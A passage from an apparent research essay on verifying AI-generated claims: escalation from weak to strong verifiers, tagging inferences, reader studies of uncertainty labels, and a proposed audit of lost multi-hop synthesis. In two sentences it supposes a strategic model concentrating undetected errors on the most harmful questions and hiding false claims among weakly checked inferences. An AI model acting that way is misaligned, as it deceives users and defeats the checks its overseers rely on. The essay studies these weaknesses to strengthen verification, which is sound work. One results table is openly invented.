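| Two thresholds, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

On the hardest mathematics problems tested, it reached 60% accuracy with about 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the strong verifier judged every answer. The reduction in strong checks was smaller here because the weak scores were less decisive.

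Both strong verifiers had the right answers to compare with. An engineer with all three documents could check the overdue claim in the same way. Nobody has a known right answer for the neglect judgement, so even the strongest available verifier might be unsure.

### Where synthesized claims would land

Escalation protects synthesis only if correct conclusions score high enough to avoid outright rejection. The mathematics experiment gives some indirect evidence:

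| Problem difficulty | Answers correct | Average score, correct answers | Average score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Level 5 | 47.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Correct answers to the hardest problems averaged 0.64, which falls in the middle band with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9. If synthesized claims behave like these answers, most of the correct ones would get a strong check.

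But the weak verifier here was a general language model that read each solution in full. A small fact-checking model that sees one source at a time may give the overdue claim a very low score. The policy would then reject the claim outright, unless it was one of the few selected for a random check.

A low target for Type II error doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the average over all answers. Suppose the policy rejects 2 of 90 correct one-hop claims and 3 of 10 correct multi-hop claims. It meets a 5% target overall while rejecting 30% of the correct multi-hop claims. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average. A strategic model could exploit the same weakness by saving its undetected errors for the most harmful questions.

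A developer could run the algorithm separately on multi-hop claims, with separate thresholds. The guarantee holds for any stream of answers, so it would apply to these claims alone, but its margin of error shrinks slowly. The proven limit on the error rate is still about 10 percentage points above the target with 10,000 correct multi-hop claims, random checks on 10% of confident verdicts, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence. In the mathematics experiments, however, actual error rates were within one percentage point of a 5% target.

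### A checked core and marked inferences

Developers can also let a model keep its conclusions but separate them from the claims a weak verifier can confirm. In an answer about the pump, the first part would give the three basic facts with their sources. The second would give the overdue claim and the neglect judgement, each labelled and listed with its premises.

The weak verifier would determine what may appear in the first part. In the second, a program would check that the listed premises exist, and a stronger verifier or the reader would judge whether they support the conclusion. If the weak verifier's score covers only the first part, training gives the model no incentive to drop conclusions from the second. The developer would still need a separate reward for good conclusions, or the model might fill the second part with guesses.

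*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a related system for AI agents that use tools such as email search. The software that runs the tools gives each call a signed receipt that the model can't forge. The model tags each claim as a direct result, an inference or one of several other kinds, and cites the receipt behind it. For example, a model might infer from Alice's emails that she seems stressed about a project, though she never writes this. A verifier that can only accept or reject would have to either confirm something the emails don't contain or reject a reasonable inference. Basu's system presents the claim as an inference and checks that the emails exist.

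This check is easy to pass because emails can exist without showing any stress. Models also followed the tagging instructions only about 85% to 92% of the time, and Basu notes that the tags depend on the model's cooperation. A strategic model could put a false claim among the inferences, where checking is weakest. In high-stakes settings, a strong verifier should therefore review the inferences before anyone acts on them.

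### What readers do with the labels

A limited search found no reader test of this complete two-part design, but several studies have tested similar ones.

The closest study is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw each answer as a central claim connected to supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty score. Another group saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was about the same, at 64.6% for the first group and 65.7% for the second. But the first group clicked a source link on only 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the second, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The layout seems to have replaced some outside checking without making people's answers more accurate. The model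 estimated its own uncertainty, and such estimates are often overconfident, so better ones might have helped more.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that marks which claims in an answer the source papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used this interface and an ordinary citation interface to edit text written by a model. They trusted the model less with the new interface (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22) but kept about as much of its text. They also found the new interface harder to use. Readers can evidently become more suspicious without acting on it, especially when they are short of time.

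Other designs had better results. In a lab study, *Attribution Gradients* (2025) let readers open a citation in small steps, from the claim to an excerpt and then to the sources cited in that excerpt. These readers revised AI-written claims substantially better than people who used a chatbot to question the papers, with similar effort. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the facts behind an answer helped people check it faster, but warns that misleading references can make people trust wrong answers. In a fact-checking study by Greta Warren and colleagues, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people consistently used the underlying evidence to judge an AI system's claims.

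Together, these studies support putting the relevant passages next to each inference rather than relying on a label or a percentage. They also show why a developer should test the layout before counting on it. If labels lowered the catch rate in the first example from 50% to 30%, the break-even harm would fall from 34 to about 24.

### An audit for narrowing

The values in these calculations depend on how many correct conclusions a check removes. To measure this for training, a researcher could run the following audit:

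1. Collect open questions with several sources each. Before seeing any answers, have experts list the important conclusions that need at least two of the sources.
2. Train two copies of the same model in the same way, except that one copy's verifier is better at multi-hop claims.
3. Have the original model and both trained copies answer new questions at about the same length.
4. Count the correct, relevant claims in each answer by number of hops, and record how many of the experts' conclusions appear.

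Researchers should compare answers of the same length because training often shortens answers, which can remove every kind of claim. But under a length limit, including more facts leaves less room for conclusions, so researchers should also report results without a limit. Either people who don't know which model wrote an answer or a strong verifier not used in training should judge the claims.

The rest of the scoring also has to stay the same, because Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the recall setting or the judge affected factuality scores more than any training method did. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers.

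The experts' list makes up for weaknesses in counting hops. Automatic counting includes plain restatements and can miss real synthesis. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a shop is open on Monday and on Tuesday, but neither fact directly matches the claim that it is open two days a week.

The hardest part is finding two verifiers that differ only in multi-hop skill. One possible pair is MiniCheck and FactCG, which Lei and colleagues trained with added multi-hop examples. But the DeBERTa version of FactCG also outscored MiniCheck's on the general benchmark, 77.2% to 74.1%, so multi-hop skill isn't their only difference. Seo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter verifiers, one with multi-hop examples and one without, that are a closer match because their scores on that benchmark are nearly equal.

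A simpler option is to use one verifier in both runs, but show it the sources one at a time in the first run and all together in the second. The researcher would then adjust the thresholds so that both versions make about the same errors on one-hop claims. Here is an invented result for answers of about 200 words:

| Model | Correct one-hop claims | Correct multi-hop claims | Experts' conclusions included |
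|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Trained with sources shown one at a time | 7.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Trained with sources shown together | 6.6 | 1.8 | 45% |

Most of the lost synthesis here comes from the verifier's inability to combine sources, because the second trained model loses only 0.2 multi-hop claims per answer. If both trained models had dropped to 0.8, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as a reward that discourages any risky claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a drop from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 1,600 expert conclusions per model, or somewhat fewer if they compared answers to the same questions.

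A limited search found no study that has done all this. Pham and colleagues come closest. They measured copying, refusals, and how much of a reference answer each model covered. Average coverage was 45.0% before training. It fell to 42.0% after training with the support reward and a drift penalty, and to 31.4% with the copying penalty, but rose to 46.8% with Authored-Sentence Credit. Training on support therefore doesn't always make a model leave out expected content.

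They didn't sort the reference content by the number of passages it needs, and every method used the same verifier. The lost coverage could therefore have been plain facts, synthesis or both. A researcher could label the reference content this way and repeat the training with a verifier that is better at combining passages.
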